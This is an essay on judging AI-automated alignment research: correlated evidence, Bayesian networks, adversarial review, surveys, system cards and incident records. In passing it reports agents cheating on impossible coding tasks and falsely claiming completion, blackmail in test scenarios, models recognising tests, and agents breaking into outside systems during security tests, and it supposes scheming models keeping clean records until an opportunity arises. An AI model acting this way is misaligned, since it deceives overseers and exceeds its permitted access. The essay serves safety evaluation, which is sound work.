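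Some alignment research is easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates empirical research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, in which people have to rely on thinking a question through. He is more optimistic about evaluating empirical research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science and a much weaker one in fields like philosophy. Bowkis and colleagues add that even experiments involve judgement, because someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a realistic situation and decide what the result implies for a different model.

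Scientists have often made such judgements badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but a company that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

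### Ten papers that share an assumption

To illustrate the third and fourth steps, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might rest on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, so the following ones are invented.

A reader might start with even odds that a model is safe, then read ten papers whose results are each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the ten results are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1. The chance that it is unsafe is then about 0.002%.

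Now suppose that all ten papers rest on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe model would produce the same favourable results as a safe one. With n papers and a chance q that the assumption is false, the odds that the model is unsafe are

L = q + (1 − q) / 3^n

to 1, which makes the probability L / (1 + L). For ten papers, this is about 17%.

| Number of papers | Chance the model is unsafe if the papers are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
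|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 17% |

When papers share an assumption, adding more of them after the first few makes almost no difference, just as averaging more measures stops helping when their errors are correlated. Ten such papers together provide less evidence than two independent papers would. The chance that the model is unsafe then depends almost entirely on the chance that the shared assumption is false. If the assumption had a 5% chance of being false, the model would have about a 5% chance of being unsafe.

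An evaluator who knows about the shared assumption can lower the risk by looking for evidence that does not depend on it. One more such paper, as informative as the others, would lower the risk from 17% to 6%. If five of the original ten papers had rested on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, the risk would have been 4%.

Besides shared assumptions, errors can be correlated because AI agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes and human reviewers share biases. Some dependencies between papers are easy to find, such as a shared technique, but checking papers two at a time can miss a dependency that involves three or more. Dependencies can also change suddenly. For example, many studies may assume that a model cannot interfere with its own training, and they could all become unreliable at once if a new model learns to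 do so.

### What changes when AI agents do the research

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps study and assess the next, and people gradually hand over more of the work to the agents. The agents in their argument make mistakes but are not trying to sabotage anything, and training affects which mistakes remain.

Developers reward agents for research that human reviewers approve of, so the surviving errors tend to be those that reviewers miss. Suppose that 20 of every 100 papers contain an obvious error and another 10 contain a subtle one, and that reviewers catch every obvious error but no subtle ones. If training then reduces the obvious errors from 20 to 2, reviewers see the error rate fall from 20% to 2%, but the actual error rate among the papers they approve falls only from 12.5% to about 10%.

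Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Agents can write more papers than people have time to read carefully, and their arguments may eventually use concepts that people cannot follow. If agents also design the measures, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

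Current agents produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they do not compare agents' error rates with those of human researchers. The prediction that automation will make errors harder to find is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly yet.

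Even if the prediction is right, decision-makers can avoid overconfidence. If they know that AI-written papers may share hidden flaws, they can give a thousand such papers no more weight than a few written by people. The main downside would then be that automation achieved less than its supporters had hoped, which is much better than releasing a dangerous model by mistake.

### Checking the combined evidence

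Engineers showing that a system is safe sometimes draw a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which boxes stand for claims and arrows show which claims affect the probability of others. In the ten-paper example, each paper would have one arrow from the claim that the model is safe and another from the shared assumption. A computer could then calculate the 17% and show which new study would reduce it most.

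The network includes only the dependencies that somebody has thought of, and most of its probabilities are judgements. An evaluator can partly allow for this by adding a box for an unknown flaw that affects all the evidence. The evaluator has to guess the flaw's probability, but leaving out the box would amount to assuming it is zero. If the probability is set at 3% and the prior odds are even, the estimated risk can never fall below about 2.9%, however many papers the agents write.

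Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent periodically condense a large collection of papers into a few new studies meant to capture its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the measure of how good the condensed version is. People could read a few studies much more carefully than a thousand. But if the original papers share a false assumption, a condensed version that reproduces their conclusions perfectly will be just as wrong. Having an agent pick out the most important existing papers has a similar drawback, because people must then trust its choice.

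Adversarial review can show how many errors a review process misses. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team tries to find them with the help of other agents. Suppose the blue team finds 40 of 50 hidden errors, along with 12 that nobody planted. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 15 of them, and about 3 remain. More probably remain, because training has already removed many of the errors that people notice easily.

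Reviewers can also use the *Delphi method*, a form of structured expert judgement in which experts revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The method does not remove a belief that all the experts held at the start.

Predicting experimental results in advance is more useful, because it can test the shared assumption. Suppose an experiment has a 90% chance of a certain result if the assumption is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the result occurs, the chance that the assumption is false falls from 20% to 8%, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 17% to 7%. Researchers who doubt the assumption should help design the experiment, since its supporters may choose one that would give the predicted result even if the assumption were false.

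Bowkis and colleagues consider training AI agents to make such predictions, in the hope that they will also learn to predict whether a model would scheme. They point out that an agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns only how models behave in those tests, so accurate predictions will not help if the tests do not measure honesty. Researchers can separately check whether an agent combines evidence well by asking it to forecast groups of related events whose outcomes will eventually be known.

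### Surveys, system cards and outside evaluators

Companies also survey their own staff. Anthropic asked employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and METR criticised the survey for its coarse questions. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), 16 people answered, and the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. The survey measured capability, but one about alignment could have the same faults.

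Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and afterwards reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured these employees, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure. Imagine that five of 16 people believe a model is dangerous, but two of them misread the question and answer that it is safe, while two others make the opposite mistake. The survey still shows five worried people, the correct number. If the company then checks only those five answers, it will correct two and report three.

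METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use. An outside evaluator can therefore add evidence with different sources of error, as well as check a company's reasoning. METR's independence was limited, though, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not remove anything, and it had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared.

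System cards, the reports companies publish with new models, often assess a model by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is reasonable when two models are similar, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the assessment of Opus 5. The two assessments should not count as independent evidence that the company's models are safe.

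Verbal ratings can also hide a change in risk between models. Anthropic (2026) rated Claude Sonnet 5 as posing "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". If "very low" covers everything below 1%, the risk could rise from 0.1% to 0.5% without the label changing. To show progress, a company needs to publish a numerical range, or at least state, as Anthropic did, whether the risk has risen or fallen.

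Experts outside the company can take a broader view, but their estimates are hard to compare. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and a large investment in safety. These estimates cover different events under different conditions, so their average would mean very little.

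Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, so a survey of experts would be more useful if it also included questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a training method that makes one model more honest will do the same for its successor. Evaluators could then give more weight to the experts who predicted well, though skill at short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

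### Problems found after release

Incident records cover what AI systems do outside the situations that researchers designed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The companies had meant to confine the agents to the tests, so the incidents revealed faults in the safeguards as well as in the agents' behaviour. A faulty safeguard makes every test that depended on it less trustworthy. The incidents are weaker evidence about what the agents intended, because some agents may have mistaken the real systems for part of the test.

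Evidence from incidents arrives late because the behaviour has to occur, someone has to notice it and trace it to an AI system, and the company has to make it public. Some of Anthropic's cases happened about three months before the company disclosed them. By the time outsiders can study an incident, the company may have replaced the model involved.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of progress on its own. If a company records two incidents in 10 million sessions one year and six in 60 million the next, the number has tripled but the rate has halved. If the company has also become better at finding incidents, the true rate may have fallen by more than half.

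A clean incident record doesn't rule out serious problems. If a model completes a million sessions without a recorded serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million at 95% confidence, or 30 per million if people notice only one serious incident in ten. Both limits assume that future sessions will resemble past ones. A scheming model might behave well, and keep a clean record, until it had an opportunity to do something more damaging. Incident records are therefore much better for finding common faults than for ruling out scheming, the fault that Bowkis and colleagues fear most.

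### Whether companies can still learn from their mistakes

Some researchers think companies can correct errors as they go. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that in early 2025 he was worried by models that cheated on programming tests and deceived people. Over the following months, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did much better in automated audits. Leike calls these audits "very imperfect", but other tests and users' impressions also pointed to improvement. He reports that simple changes to the training data had nearly eliminated one group of problems, including blackmail in test scenarios.

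The newer models might have seemed to improve only because they had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic checked this with Claude Opus 4.5 by removing training data that had made the model more aware of being tested. Afterwards the model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. If test awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, misbehaviour should have increased. This is good evidence that the progress was real for that model, although Leike does not claim to know whether the same is true of other companies' models.

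Other researchers add that progress between models has been gradual. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety partly because he thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He does not expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because building one takes a lot of money and its abilities improve slowly during training.

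People can learn only from mistakes they can see. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a software manager who judges developers by the number of error messages. The developers remove the messages, so the manager's figures improve while the software fails silently and customers' problems go unrepaired. An AI company could make the same mistake if it trained its models until its auditors stopped complaining. The intrusions of 2026 involved models that Anthropic built after the improvements Leike describes, so those improvements did not prevent every serious problem.

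Leike accepts that alignment is still in "easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce. He does not expect today's methods to work in the same way once people can't. He plans to build a model that is about as good as people at alignment research, check its work while people can still follow it, and let it work on aligning models whose output people can't understand. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can check this work reliably enough even at that stage, since much of it requires judgements that people often get wrong.

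Griffin identifies two questions behind this disagreement: how much we can learn about far more capable models by studying current ones, and how large the gaps in capability between successive models will be. If the gaps stay small, a company will more often be able to survive and repair the problems that a mistaken assessment causes. The company also needs enough time between releases to discover those problems. If incidents take three months to come to light and the company releases a new model every two months, it will have released at least one successor before it learns what went wrong.
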